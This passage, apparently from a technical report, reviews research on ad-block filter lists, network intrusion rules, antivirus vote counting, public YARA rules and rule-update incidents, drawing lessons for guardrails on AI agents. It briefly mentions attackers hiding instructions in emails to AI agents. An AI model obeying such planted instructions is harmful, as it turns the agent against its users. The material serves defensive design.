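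The researchers built this into Adblock Plus and visited the 10,000 sites again. The short list blocked 31,446 requests in advance and missed 138 that the background check then caught, so it did more than 99% of the blocking. The list gained 186 rules during these visits. The average wait per request fell by 62.5%, to 0.21 milliseconds. The browser did no less work in total, since it still checked nearly all the rules.

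This test was rather favourable to the method because the short list consisted of rules that had matched on these same sites. It would probably catch a smaller share on other sites. The browser also contacted about 5% more outside parties with the new method than with the full list, although some of that increase may be due to changes in the pages between visits.

The drawback is that something unwanted loads once before a rarely used rule takes effect, which is tolerable for an advert. A guardrail for an agent can't use the same method on commands that do irreversible damage, because a background check would find the harmful command after it had run. It could still check the most frequently used rules first, as long as it finished the whole list before allowing the command.

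### Months to notice an error, days to fix it

An unused rule wastes a little time, but a rule that matches the wrong thing can break a website. Alrizah and colleagues collected 23,240 forum threads, 5,272 about harmless content that EasyList had blocked (false positives) and 17,968 about adverts it had missed. They then tried to match each report to the version of the list that fixed the problem, accepting a match only if an editor had replied to the report and pointed to a new version made within a day of the reply. This left 5,284 reports, of which 1,584 (30%) were about false positives.

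Finding out when a false positive began took more work. The researchers fetched old copies of the affected page from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, and applied the version of EasyList that contained the fix and the version just before it. Anything that only the earlier version blocked was the harmless content. They then searched the archive and the list's history for the period when that content and the faulty rule had both existed. They reproduced the error on 570 of 2,203 pages.

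More than half of these errors lasted over a month before anyone reported them. About 15% were reported within a day, and fewer than a quarter within four days. The longest delays were on sites with too little traffic to appear in Alexa's ranking.

The sample may be biased in either direction. Archived copies are more likely to capture an error that lasts for months than one that lasts an afternoon, which would make delays look longer than they typically are. But the sample also omits errors that nobody reported, some of which may have lasted for years.

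Once a report arrived, the editors were much quicker. Alrizah and colleagues give an average of 2.09 days to fix a false positive and 6.05 days to fix a missed advert. These averages give equal weight to each of seven groups of reporters, however many reports each group sent. If every report counts equally instead, the averages are about 2.5 and 4.5 days.

| Who reported | False positives | Average days to fix | Missed adverts | Average days to fix |
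|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous users | 530 | 2.37 | 853 | 1.80 |
| New members | 371 | 3.94 | 307 | 9.31 |
| Senior members | 160 | 2.31 | 749 | 6.42 |
| Ad-blocker developers | 83 | 1.80 | 99 | 16.30 |
| Editors of other lists | 105 | 1.65 | 603 | 2.65 |
| Veterans | 255 | 1.95 | 751 | 5.34 |
| EasyList editors | 80 | 0.58 | 338 | 0.52 |

The averages cover only reports that led to a fix, and many did not. Among the threads about missed adverts, 29% received no reply. Editors rejected about a fifth, most often because the report lacked details they needed. About 8% of the rejected reports were due to an infection on the user's computer that inserted adverts into pages, not a fault in the list.

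Anonymous users and new members sent 57% of the reports about false positives but only 31% of those about missed adverts. They also reported proportionally more false positives on less popular sites. Many of them may have been site owners who had no other reason to visit the forum, though the data can't confirm this. If so, the project learned of many false positives only because the affected owners worked out that a shared list was responsible and found where to complain.

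Alrizah and colleagues attributed about two thirds of the errors to EasyList's editors and the rest to website designers. They blamed the editors when a new rule caught content that was already on a page, and the designer when new content had a name or address that an existing rule covered. This convention is harsh on designers who have never heard of EasyList, but it separates rules that were wrong when written from rules that became wrong later.

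Most of the editors' mistakes came from broad, generic rules. Among the faulty rules that blocked addresses, 68% matched a piece of text anywhere in the address, without naming a domain. A faulty rule of this kind may cause errors on many sites at once, but prohibiting them all would also remove heavily used rules, including the one that matched nearly 750,000 times in the 2018 crawl.

Editors wrote 54% of the faulty rules as new rules and produced another 18% by changing existing ones. About 11% arrived when EasyList absorbed other lists, so a maintainer who merges two rule sets needs to test the combined set, even if both have long been in use.

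### From the fix to the user's browser

For most of the period that Alrizah and colleagues studied, ad blockers were supposed to download a new copy of EasyList every four days. Adblock Plus later shortened this to one day. More frequent downloads put more load on the servers that distribute the list, which have at times been overwhelmed. The four-day interval made little difference for a typical false positive, which went unnoticed for more than a month, took two or three days to fix, and then lasted at most four more days until ad blockers updated. The delay matters much more against advertisers who change their addresses within days.

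Some browsers add further delay. On iPhones, an ad blocker has to give the browser its rules in advance instead of examining each request itself, and the browser converts the rules into its own format every time they change. Snyder and colleagues found that converting 40,000 rules took 7.4 seconds on an iPhone X and 11.6 seconds on an older iPhone 6s, while 1,000 rules took a quarter of a second on the iPhone X. Apple also capped the number of rules at 50,000. EasyList nearly filled this quota, mostly with idle rules, so people who read in other languages had little room to add a regional list.

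Chrome's Manifest V3, a specification for browser extensions that Google had only proposed when Snyder and colleagues wrote, takes the same approach. The extension declares its patterns and the browser matches them, which keeps a malicious extension from tampering with requests. But a rule packaged inside an extension can reach users only when the extension updates. If the extension store reviews each update first, users must wait for that review as well as for the maintainers to find and fix the problem.

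### How advertisers respond

Some advertisers join Acceptable Ads, a programme under which Adblock Plus allows certain adverts, and others try to evade the filter rules. The two large studies seem to disagree about how often evasion succeeds.

Snyder and colleagues looked for advertisers evading EasyList's rules by tracking files of at least 50 KB, which they identified by hash, that were affected by rules at least 14 days old. If an advertiser moves a file to escape a new rule, the same file should turn up at a new address, and the amount of blocking should rise when the rule appears and then fall back. Blocking did not, in general, fall back to its earlier level, so they concluded that advertisers as a whole were not evading the rules. They did find individual cases, in four categories that total 1,945, and in 1,612 of these the file had moved to a different domain. Some of the moves may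 have had nothing to do with EasyList. A single change from one Google domain to another accounts for 499 of them, and the researchers could not tell from matching files why a company had moved them.

Alrizah and colleagues instead tracked ad servers, using four years of traffic estimates for 6,903 domains. For 1,400 of them, they compared 30 traffic records from before EasyList listed the domain with 30 from afterwards. Traffic changed significantly for only about 60% of the 1,400.

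The data don't show whether the other 40% evaded the list. Most people don't use an ad blocker, and their browsers keep contacting a server after EasyList adds it. A server might therefore lose every visitor who has a blocker without the test detecting a change in its total traffic.

A fall in traffic doesn't prove that the list succeeded, either. In the full set, 52% of the domains had lost all their traffic three days after EasyList listed them. Blocking alone could hardly do this, because visitors without a blocker would have kept coming. More likely, the ad networks had dropped those domains and moved on. Most of them were brand new, and EasyList had listed 84% of them on the day their traffic began. Some of the 60% counted as "affected" may therefore be cases of successful evasion.

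The two findings are compatible if most advertisers do nothing and a few evade persistently, and other figures from Alrizah and colleagues suggest this. They found 311 sites that had altered the code around their adverts to escape a rule, and 88% of these were clients of one ad network, Yavli. Another 644 sites had changed the addresses of their adverts, and nearly half were also Yavli clients. Behaviour this concentrated would barely change an average over all advertisers. Snyder's team would also have missed adverts smaller than 50 KB.

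How quickly EasyList responded to a change depended on how it learned of it. When a site altered the code around its adverts, the editors usually had to wait for a user to complain, and they took 10.3 days on average over 553 cases. For new domains, the project ran a program that watched certain sites and could often list a domain the same day. These fast additions accumulated. By January 2019, editors had added 8,541 domains belonging to the ad network PopAds and removed only 38. If PopAds had stopped using most of them, as the traffic figures suggest, this one network accounted for thousands of idle rules.

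An outdated exception rule does more harm than an outdated blocking rule because it leaves a gap in the blocking. EasyList's editors cleared out old exceptions 82 times in nine years, removing 353 domains, but they missed others for years. One exception, added in November 2010, was meant for a site that disappeared in May 2016. Somebody then used it to deliver adverts until the editors removed it in January 2017. Another exception dated from January 2014, and nobody noticed its misuse until November 2016. Deleting unused exceptions can cause false positives, so someone has to check whether each one's target still exists.

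Snyder and colleagues suggest two reasons why most advertisers don't change their addresses to evade EasyList. Doing so breaks any page that still uses the old addresses, and it stops browsers from reusing stored copies of files, which makes the adverts more expensive to deliver. These drawbacks may not deter people who attack AI agents. Someone who hides instructions in a single email doesn't need a permanent address and loses little by rewriting the message for each attempt.

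### More rules don't guarantee more coverage

If idle rules are so common, a list's length should be a poor guide to how well it works. Böttger and colleagues tested this with regional lists, which volunteers write for adverts and trackers common in particular countries. They removed the rules each list shared with EasyList and compared the rest. The French list's 20,393 remaining rules matched about 7% as many requests as EasyList did, while the German list's 5,532 matched 41% as many. Only three lists worked best in the region they were meant for. The number of requests a list matched did not correlate significantly with its number of commits or the size of its community, but with so few lists, the study could have missed a real relationship.

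It is also unclear whether the researchers applied the rules correctly. They report that one rule in the Chinese list, intended for images on two websites, matched content from 17,275 domains, and they suspect that whoever wrote it made a mistake. A similar rule in the Indian list, meant for ten news and business sites, matched 3,113. But both rules, as printed, include an option that restricts them to requests from the intended sites. The fault may therefore lie in the matching software or in how the researchers used it. If so, some regional lists did worse than the study reports. The finding that most rules were idle would still stand, because this kind of error overstates how often rules match.

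Some websites run scripts that detect ad blockers and ask visitors to switch them off, and volunteers write rules against these scripts. *The Ad Wars* (Iqbal, Shafiq and Qian, 2017) compared two collections of such rules that were similar in length but performed differently. One was the Anti-Adblock Killer List, which a single developer known as "reek" started in 2014. The other combined the relevant parts of EasyList with a companion list from the same project. The researchers ran old versions of both on archived copies of the 5,000 most popular sites, and later ran current versions on the live web.

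| | Anti-Adblock Killer List | EasyList's anti-adblock rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in July 2016 | 1,811 | 1,483 |
| Share of the top 5,000 sites matched | 8.7% | 0.4% |
| Share of the top 100,000 sites matched, April 2017 | 5.0% | 0.2% |
| Rule in place within 100 days of the script's appearance | 32% | 82% |
| Domains with exceptions, for each domain with blocking rules | about 1 | about 4 |
| Updates | about monthly, then none after November 2016 | almost daily |

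The two collections had only 282 domains in common, out of about 1,400 in each. EasyList's editors relied on a few broad rules with many exceptions, while the Anti-Adblock Killer List had more rules that blocked the scripts directly. EasyList's broad rules were in place before a site installed a script in 42% of cases, compared with 23% for the Anti-Adblock Killer List.

A consumer would have found it hard to choose between them in 2017, because the list with far better coverage was slower to add rules and its author had stopped updating it. The coverage figures would also include any false positives, since Iqbal and colleagues treated every match as a correct detection. The speed percentages appear to include only sites that the list eventually matched. For EasyList that was 16 sites in the July 2016 copies, so its 82% may rest on only those 16.

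Both collections probably missed most of the anti-adblock scripts. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Disrupting Anti-Adblockers Using Differential Execution Analysis*, loaded pages with and without an ad blocker and compared how the pages' code ran. They found attempts to detect the blocker on 30.5% of the 10,000 most popular sites. When they checked a third of those sites by hand, more than 90% showed visitors no sign of the detection. Volunteers who rely on user complaints are unlikely to hear about scripts with no visible effect.

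## Snort, YARA and antivirus signatures: measurements and interviews

Companies that monitor networks have better information about their rules than EasyList's volunteers have about theirs. The companies log every alert and employ analysts to decide which ones matter, usually in a security operations centre. Researchers have analysed these logs and interviewed the analysts. Other researchers have tested antivirus engines and public YARA rules on collections of files.

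### Which network rules fire, and which ones matter

Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán (2022), in *Ruling the Rules*, worked with a company that monitors hundreds of clients' networks. The paper doesn't name the company, but NCC Group's *Ruling the rules* attributes the findings to the rule sets of the security company Fox-IT. The company used four sets, with about 130,000 rules in total: the Snort and Suricata versions of the commercial Emerging Threats Pro set, Talos's commercial Snort set, and a set written by its own staff. The alert logs run from mid-2009 to mid-2018.

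An analyst decides whether each alert deserves a closer look. If it does, the analyst groups it with related alerts into an incident, investigates, and labels the result.

| | Incidents | Alerts involved | Rules involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts | – | 62,321,663 | 19,744 |
| All incidents | 150,437 | 735,262 | 6,720 |
| True positives | 69,471 | 674,177 | 4,731 |
| Risky to the client | 13,589 | 157,388 | 2,618 |
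| Successful attacks | 106 | 734 | 80 |

The company received an average of about 19,000 alerts a day, and fewer than 50 of them belonged to a risky incident. This is the base-rate problem Axelsson described, although many of the other alerts were correct. For example, strangers constantly scan networks for weaknesses, and an alert about a scan is correct even if nobody investigates it.

A few rules produced most of the alerts. Just 672, or 0.5% of the total, accounted for 80% of them, but only 89 of those 672 ever contributed to an incident. Incidents were spread much more evenly, and it took 4,806 rules to account for 80% of them. (The paper's abstract gives the 0.5% figure for incidents as well as alerts, which its detailed results contradict.)

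A company that kept only its busiest rules would therefore have kept mostly noise. A short list of busy rules worked well for EasyList because blocked adverts matter about equally, whereas network alerts differ enormously in importance. The busy rules also changed over time. Each year, 200 to 250 rules produced 80% of the alerts, but only 18% to 50% of those rules were the same from one year to the next. Vermeer and colleagues examined a random 50 of the 672 rules and found that 28% had been quiet until a single event set them off, sometimes thousands of times in a day.

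About 85% of the rules never produced an alert. This figure is rough because the company kept copies of the commercial sets only from 2018 or 2019, around the time the alert logs ended. Rules written after the logs ended count as silent although they could not have appeared in them. Commercial rules that their maintainers deleted before the copies began are missing.

It is also unclear how many investigations found no real threat. The paper reports that 16% of incidents were false positives, but its table counts fewer than half of all incidents as true positives. Many incidents may have had no label or no linked alerts. In the table, incidents that weren't true positives average fewer than one alert each, which shouldn't be possible.

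### How network rules change

All four sets grew during the study, despite occasional purges. Their maintainers treated existing rules quite differently.

| | Emerging Threats (Snort) | Emerging Threats (Suricata) | Talos | Company's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules at start and end | 46,074 to 53,000 | 39,546 to 43,863 | 9,908 to 12,760 | 20 to 2,065 |
| Rules never meaningfully updated | 84% | 68% | 97% | 65% |
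| Sampled updates that replaced information about attackers | 100% | 100% | 0% | 22% |
| Sampled updates that made a rule narrower | 0% | 0% | 30% | 36% |
| Sampled updates that made a rule broader | 0% | 0% | 24% | 10% |

Each sample contains 50 updates from one set, all of which could affect what a rule detects. Maintainers of the Emerging Threats sets mainly replaced addresses and domain names that attackers no longer used, and they removed many outdated rules of the same type in large purges. Talos's set had few such rules, and its maintainers changed detection logic only 355 times in about two years across nearly 13,000 rules.

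The company's own rule writers worked alongside the analysts and could see which rules wasted the analysts' time. They changed a rule's detection logic 1.38 times on average if it had contributed to at least one false-positive incident, compared with 0.45 times if all its incidents were genuine. They also updated rules behind false positives sooner, after a median of 13 days, compared with more than 30 for most other categories. The company's experience did not influence the commercial rule sets, whose maintainers presumably never learned of most of the false alarms the company investigated.

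This may be why the company's own rules did better. Vermeer and colleagues calculated each rule's precision, counting incidents instead of alerts. The average was 0.74 for the company's rules, 0.68 for Emerging Threats and 0.65 for Talos. The company's rules appeared in 27% of true-positive incidents, although they made up about 3% of the rules. However, these figures leave out the 99% of alerts that nobody investigated, and the analysts who labelled the incidents were judging their colleagues' work.

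The company's rules contributed to the most incidents per week soon after their release, and the number levelled off within several weeks. Attackers may have moved on to other methods, or clients may have fixed the weaknesses involved. Either explanation suggests that a 30-day delay right after a rule's release, like the one for registered users of Talos's rules, reduces protection more than the same delay would later in the rule's life.

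Only a few dozen of the rule sets' more than 110,000 distinct detection patterns appeared in more than one source. Two people can detect the same threat with different patterns, so this comparison could understate the overlap. But an earlier study by Asad and Gashi, which ran four rule sets on part of a university network, found hardly any overlap in the alerts either. Combining rule sets should therefore catch more attacks but also produce more false positives.

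### Counting antivirus engines as votes

Many antivirus engines agree with each other because they aren't independent. VirusTotal uses about 70 engines, and people often treat the number that flag a file as a vote. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 93 academic papers that explained how they used VirusTotal results. Of these, 82 set a minimum number or share of engines that had to flag a file, and 50 called a file malicious if even one engine flagged it.

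To test this practice, the researchers chose 14,423 Windows programs that users had submitted for the first time on 31 August 2018. About half had been flagged as malicious by at least one engine. VirusTotal then rescanned the files every day for over a year, and the researchers recorded the verdicts of 65 engines.

The verdicts changed 2.57 million times. About 68% of the changes were part of brief reversals, in which an engine switched its verdict and switched back the next day. Two thirds of all changes followed an update to the engine. Another 15% happened even though the engine's version and update date were the same, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

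Under the one-vote rule, 41.6% of the files counted as malicious on some days and harmless on others. Requiring two votes reduced this to 3.1%, because changes by different engines tended to cancel out. The share rose again at very high thresholds, to 30% at 40 votes and 45% at 50.

A stable count can still be wrong if several engines make the same mistake. Zhu and colleagues found that 16 of the 65 engines fell into five groups whose members gave nearly identical verdicts. The largest group had six engines, including BitDefender, GData and Emsisoft, and any two of them gave almost the same sequence of verdicts on about 98% of the files. Some of the smaller groups are easy to explain, since ZoneAlarm, for example, uses Kaspersky's engine. If each group counts as one source, the 65 engines represent at most 54 sources.

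If a researcher labels a file malicious when at least five engines flag it, a mistake shared by all six engines in the largest group is enough to mislabel a harmless file, even if the other 59 engines don't flag it.

The researchers also measured how often an engine switched its verdict within seven days of another engine making the same switch. F-Secure, AegisLab, Comodo and Arcabit frequently followed others. This doesn't prove they copied, since two engines may react to the same outside blacklist at different speeds. But in a smaller test on Android apps, the same four engines tended to switch first.

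To measure accuracy, Zhu and colleagues needed files they knew to be malicious or harmless. They made 120 disguised copies of four known ransomware programs, which encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. They disguised two harmless programs in the same way, producing 80 files, and compiled another 156 harmless programs without disguise. Legitimate companies also disguise code to protect it from copying, so an engine shouldn't treat disguise as proof that a file is malicious.

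Many antivirus engines apparently treated the disguise itself as a sign of malware. They made almost no mistakes on ordinary harmless programs, but about three quarters of the engines flagged at least one disguised harmless file, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of these files. The engines that did badly included Microsoft, McAfee and Symantec, which other researchers had chosen as especially trustworthy.

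The best threshold therefore depended on whether the harmless programs were disguised. Thresholds between 2 and 15 votes worked well when they were undisguised. When they were disguised, the researchers needed about 45 to 55 votes to reach 95% precision, and then caught only about half of the ransomware. The test files came from very few originals, so the exact numbers matter less than the finding that no single threshold suited both cases.

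Zhu and colleagues recommend giving less weight to near-identical engines, which they call "redundant votes", and scanning a file on three consecutive days to remove the brief reversals. Similar checks would make sense for anyone counting how many scanners flag an agent skill. Two products that use the same engine or import the same rules will usually agree, whether or not they are right.

VirusTotal's results also differ from what an antivirus customer sees. Of 36 engines with commercial desktop versions, 26 had higher precision on the desktop and 25 had higher recall on VirusTotal.

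### The quality of public YARA rules

People share YARA rules mainly by copying them. For *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026), Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen collected 8.4 million rules from 1,853 GitHub repositories. After they grouped near-identical rules, about 94,400 distinct ones remained, or one for every 89 collected. The 8.4 million total is so high partly because they included forks, which are copies of entire repositories.

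When the author corrects the original, the copies don't change, and most people holding copies weren't correcting them either. Only 30.7% of the repositories had changed in the past year, and the median time since the last change was 782 days.

The paper also reports that copies lagged behind the originals by a median of 4.2 years. This lag is the time between a rule's first appearance and its arrival in another repository, so it measures how slowly rules spread, not how many copies are out of date. A good rule from 2018 that someone adds to a new collection today counts as about eight years late, even if it is identical to the current original.

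A tidy rule may still be a bad one. The researchers took 14,595 rules that appeared in at least three repositories and checked them with yaraQA, a tool by the security researcher Florian Roth. It gives each rule 100 points and deducts between 1 and 70 for each problem, such as a missing description or a condition that no file could meet. The average score was 99.45. When the researchers ran the rules on real files, however, many either matched nothing or flagged far too much. One rule wrongly flagged 1,337 harmless files, which is about two thirds of the collection if it contained 2,000, as the abstract reports. (The introduction gives a smaller number of test files.)

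That rule is called `contentis_base64`, and Base64 is a common way of writing data as text. Its author may have meant it only to describe a file, not to flag it as malicious, but someone who copies thousands of rules at once is unlikely to notice the difference.

Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues suggest rejecting slow rules automatically, because they found that some slow rules also produced many false positives. Their data give little support for this. Scanning time correlated only weakly with false positives (−0.154), and the slower rules had slightly fewer of them.

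The researchers also compared the dates when 14 malware families became publicly known with the dates of the first public rules against them. Volunteers published a rule for WannaCry, a notorious ransomware outbreak, on the same day. Their first rule for Emotet took 1,236 days and their first for QakBot took 4,589. Both families spread more quietly than WannaCry. The researchers identified the first rules from file names and change notes, so they could have missed earlier rules in general collections.

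Roth started YARA Forge because he kept seeing people gather every public rule they could find and then regret it when they got false positives. The project collects rules from public repositories, converts them to a standard form, and publishes them in three packages. The Core package leaves out rules that are prone to false positives or have a low "score" or "quality" rating. Rules with a low score are often meant for threat hunting, in which an analyst searches for anything suspicious, and rules with a low quality rating may slow down scans.

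Nextron Systems' *YARA Forge Rule Sets Now Available in THOR Cloud* (2025) describes the other two rule sets. Extended adds the better threat-hunting rules, but produces somewhat more false positives and runs somewhat slower. Full includes every working rule from the public sources, which further increases false positives and reduces speed.

Packages like these let users choose a level of noise without reading thousands of rules. They also separate whether a rule works from whether it is safe to act on automatically, two decisions that people tend to merge when they copy rules. But the yaraQA results suggest that nobody can sort rules this way from their text alone.

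### Why analysts keep noisy rules

Many of the alerts that analysts dismiss come from rules that work as intended. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and then interviewed 21 from seven centres, mostly in Britain. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools often raised false alarms and 2 disagreed. Only 5 agreed that their tools often missed attacks.

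The interviewees attributed most false positives to what the researchers call benign triggers. For example, a rule may correctly report a version of Java with known weaknesses, but the company has decided to keep that version because an old system needs it, so nobody intends to act on the alert.

A central maintainer can't fix this by deleting or narrowing the rule, because another user may unknowingly still be running the old version. Rules for agents will have the same problem with commands such as `git push`. Benign triggers also make false positive rates harder to measure, because a tester who counts these triggers as errors will report a much higher rate than one who doesn't.

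Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) asked more directly about rules in *Alert Alchemy*. Between June 2020 and March 2022, they interviewed 17 people who wrote or managed network rules at nine organisations. Some organisations monitored clients' networks, while others, including a shipping company and government bodies, monitored their own.

Several interviewees kept old rules because removing one might cause them to miss a serious attack. An analyst at the company in the 2022 study said that an attacker could always go back to an old version of a tool. Keeping a rule seemed to have no downside, whereas someone would have to examine it before deciding it was safe to delete. But five of seven organisations that aimed to cover only their own or their clients' systems removed rules once the software concerned was gone. Their rule sets tended to be small enough to check by hand.

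Analysts also accept more false alarms if the threat is serious. One would tolerate a rule whose alerts were wrong half the time if it caught something dangerous early. Another said his team wrote some rules in a hurry against new threats and expected to put up with false alarms until they understood the threats better.

Other noisy rules go unfixed because they don't bother anyone enough. At one organisation, analysts could handle about 300 alerts a day and received almost exactly that many, so they had little reason to change anything. All 17 interviewees judged rules by how many alerts they produced, and 16 mentioned false positives, but only three named missed attacks, which are much harder to notice, as a main concern.

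Interview studies disagree about how much harm false positives do. Kokulu and colleagues interviewed 18 analysts and managers for a 2019 study and concluded that false positives didn't seriously affect the work. The interviewees in *Alert Alchemy* considered them a major concern but were generally satisfied with their own arrangements. The two studies could both be right if analysts keep the problem bearable by switching off the worst rules, though they would then miss an unknown number of attacks.

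### When analysts switch a rule off

The usual reason is a flood of alerts. A rule supplier decided that an old version of a Windows file-sharing protocol was unsafe and published a rule to report any use of it, though many companies still used it legitimately. When one monitoring company copied the rule into its live system, "it broke everything", an interviewee said. A colleague explained that a flood of alerts can crash the database as well as overwhelm the analysts, which leaves every client unprotected, including those that never used the protocol.

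Analysts rarely edit a shared rule to make it less noisy, because the supplier's next update would overwrite their changes. Instead, they switch the rule off and lose everything it detected, including real attacks. Vermeer and colleagues describe this as a burden suppliers impose on customers. A supplier advertises broad coverage, and each customer has to deal with the noise separately.

The organisations also had gentler ways of adapting rules:

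- Most spent several weeks getting to know a new client's network and adjusting the rules before they began full monitoring.
- Two wrote a separate set of fewer than 100 rules for every client, in consultation with the client.
- One could change a shared rule from blocking traffic to raising an alert.
- Several left common threats to a commercial set and wrote their own rules for attacks that mattered particularly to their clients.

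Blocking made people much less willing to use other people's rules. One organisation that blocked traffic automatically refused to use any outside rule sets, because every false positive would interrupt a client's business. Another had recently switched from blocking to alerting, partly for the same reason. But staff can ignore alerts. Alahmadi and colleagues recall that in 2013 the American retailer Target had a tool that could delete malicious files automatically, but its staff had disabled that function. The tool raised an alarm about the malware that was stealing customers' card details, but the company's security team ignored it.

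Guardrails that refuse an agent's tool calls are like the systems that block. If users can't add a local exception to a shared rule, as with Claude Code's deny rules for shell commands, they will probably turn the rule off, as these analysts do. A maintainer could prevent some of this by letting users keep exceptions in a separate file that updates don't overwrite, and by offering an alert-only version of each rule.

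### What makes a rule less noisy

All 17 interviewees in *Alert Alchemy* wanted rules to be specific, meaning each should look for something unique to the threat. Four disliked rules that consist of blocked addresses or domain names. One analyst estimated that 99% of the addresses and domains in commercial sets were out of date, and said he often found some that were three or four years old. Three recommended stating which networks a rule applies to, which mainly saves processing time.

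Specific rules also miss more. An interviewee who dealt with web shells, small programs that intruders leave on a web server to control it, preferred one rule that might catch 80% of them to a separate rule for each, which would have given him far more rules to write and maintain.

One company tested new rules on the traffic of its biggest customers. If a rule raised no alerts, its writers assumed it was good and released it. This is a sensible check for false positives, but a rule that can't detect anything would also pass. The company couldn't easily check for missed attacks, because a rare attack was unlikely to occur during the test.

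Preferences like these don't establish that the recommended designs work. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) examined whether they do at a commercial security operations centre whose customers include education and IT companies. The researchers combined Suricata alerts from two of the largest customers with reports on actual incidents, so they could compare rules that had helped to detect an incident with rules that had produced mainly noise. They needed the incident reports because a useless rule that never fires would look excellent if judged only by its alert count. But two customers of one centre are a narrow basis for general advice, and a design that produces little noise on their networks may produce more elsewhere.

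### Comparing the logs with the interviews

The first seven people interviewed for *Alert Alchemy* appear to be the same seven Vermeer and colleagues interviewed for the 2022 study. The two studies therefore aren't fully independent, but we can compare what people at one company said with what its records show.

The analysts were right about the value of their own rules. One analyst estimated that these rules accounted for 30% to 40% of the cases the company passed on to clients, and they appeared in 27% of the true-positive incidents in the logs. The two measures differ, but both are far above the rules' 3% share of the total.

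Testing appears more routine in the interviews than in the records. One analyst said that a new rule usually ran in a test environment for a day or two, or preferably a week. In the records, rules that went through testing and later contributed to incidents had spent a median of 11 days there. But only 21% of the rules whose incidents were all true positives had been through testing at all. Testing did stop some bad rules, since 26% of those that entered it never reached the live system.

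None of the seven mentioned that most rules never produce an alert. They had no reason to notice, because a silent rule makes no work for them. Only the logs could show how common silent rules were, but not whether a rule was there through neglect or because someone had decided to guard against a rare attack. A maintainer who wants to know this later has to record the reason when writing the rule. Interviewees in *Alert Alchemy* also requested better documentation more often than any other improvement, in 6 of the 17 interviews.

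Both kinds of evidence depend on analysts' judgement. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) tested that judgement in a field study by showing 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms that the centre had received. The employees correctly separated true alarms from false ones in 83% of cases but seldom gave a correct justification. If analysts elsewhere are similar, about one in six of the labels in a company's logs may be wrong, and analysts' explanations for keeping a rule deserve less trust than their verdicts on its alerts.

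## Incident reports: faulty updates, abandoned lists and attackers who test against signatures

When a rule update does serious damage, the company responsible often publishes an account of it. These accounts cover details that alert logs and interviews rarely do, such as which tests the faulty rule passed and how the company withdrew it. But the companies want to keep their customers, and some are more open about the technical fault than about the damage.

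### Rules that matched the wrong thing

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released signature file 5958, which included a signature for the virus W32/Wecorl.a. The signature also matched `svchost.exe`, a part of Windows that many legitimate programs use. McAfee's software tried to remove the supposed virus, and PCs running Windows XP Service Pack 3 restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections. McAfee released the file at 6 a.m. Pacific time, according to its first statement, quoted in Krebs on Security (2010). Less than five hours later, the company had taken the file off its download servers for corporate customers, and it released a corrected one that day.

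McAfee blamed a recent change to its test environment. According to the blog 404 Tech Support, a McAfee engineer had altered the environment to match a government defence customer's, and nobody had changed it back. The altered environment hid the false positive on Windows XP.

The number of affected PCs is uncertain. McAfee first estimated that the update had affected less than half of one percent of its consumers and business accounts, according to AFP's report *McAfee* (2010). IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* mentions guesses as high as 300,000 PCs, which is half of one percent of the 60 million business users McAfee said it had. But a share of accounts can't be converted directly into a number of PCs, because one account can cover thousands. Infosecurity Magazine's *McAfee blames QA process change for faulty update* cites reports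 of 50,000 affected PCs at a single multinational. A reader quoted in CRN's *McAfee Revises Statement On Affected Users In Antivirus Update Flap* had lost 60–70% of his company's PCs, about 400. According to Virus Bulletin's *McAfee offers payments to cover FP cleanup costs* (2010), the error apparently occurred only with a scan setting that was off by default, which may be why some companies lost most of their PCs and others lost none.

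Many companies used McAfee's central management tool to distribute signature files. Bruneau (2010), in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, observed that the tool seemed to have spread the faulty file faster but couldn't undo the damage, because the affected PCs were no longer on the network. Staff generally had to repair them one at a time. One executive estimated in IEEE Spectrum that each repair would take 30 minutes, and at that rate the multinational would have needed 25,000 hours. McAfee offered to reimburse reasonable repair costs. It also promised extra tests for updates that affect critical system files, and planned a large allowlist of such files to override mistaken signatures.

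Microsoft made a similar mistake in January 2023 with a Defender rule that stops macros in Office documents from calling certain Windows functions. After an update on 13 January, the rule also matched shortcuts, the files people click to open programs, and Defender deleted them. *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023) explains that this happened only to customers who had received one of four faulty builds and had set the rule to block. Customers who used audit mode, which records matches without acting on them, kept their shortcuts.

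The corrected build stopped the deletions but didn't restore anything. Microsoft wrote a script that recreated shortcuts for many of the affected programs, and later versions also searched the backup copies that Windows makes. The company was still improving the script ten days after the error. Woodgate does not explain which test missed the fault or how many machines the fault affected.

False positives like these still happen. WinFuture's *Safe Link spinnt* (2026) reports that Defender's link checker marked ordinary Google links as malware in September 2026.

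### Rules that broke the software running them

Cloudflare handles web traffic for many sites and maintains firewall rules for them. On 2 July 2019, one of its engineers released a rule against cross-site scripting, an attack that runs an attacker's code in a visitor's browser. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) explains that the rule was in "simulate" mode, so it could record matches but not block anything. Cloudflare's servers still had to check every request against the rule's pattern, which used up their processing capacity. Visitors saw error pages, and the company lost about 80% of its traffic.

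The problem was a part of the pattern equivalent to `.*.*=.*`, where each `.*` matches any text, including none. The software has to split the text before the equals sign between the first two `.*`, and it tries one split after another until the pattern matches. Matching `x=x` takes 23 steps, but with 20 x's after the equals sign it takes 555, so the work grows much faster than the text.

The rule had passed extensive tests with requests the firewall should block and others it should allow, but none of the tests measured processor use. A few weeks earlier, engineers had mistakenly removed a safeguard against runaway patterns while changing the firewall to use less processor time.

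Cloudflare needed 27 minutes to restore traffic. Engineers had identified the firewall as the cause after 18 minutes, but they couldn't log in to their control panel because it depended on the failing network. They got in by a backup route they had rarely practised using, and switched off the firewall's managed rules worldwide. Customers went without that protection for another 45 minutes while the engineers tested a fix. The company then inspected all 3,868 rules for similar patterns, restored the safeguard and began moving to pattern-matching software that limits how much processing a pattern can require.

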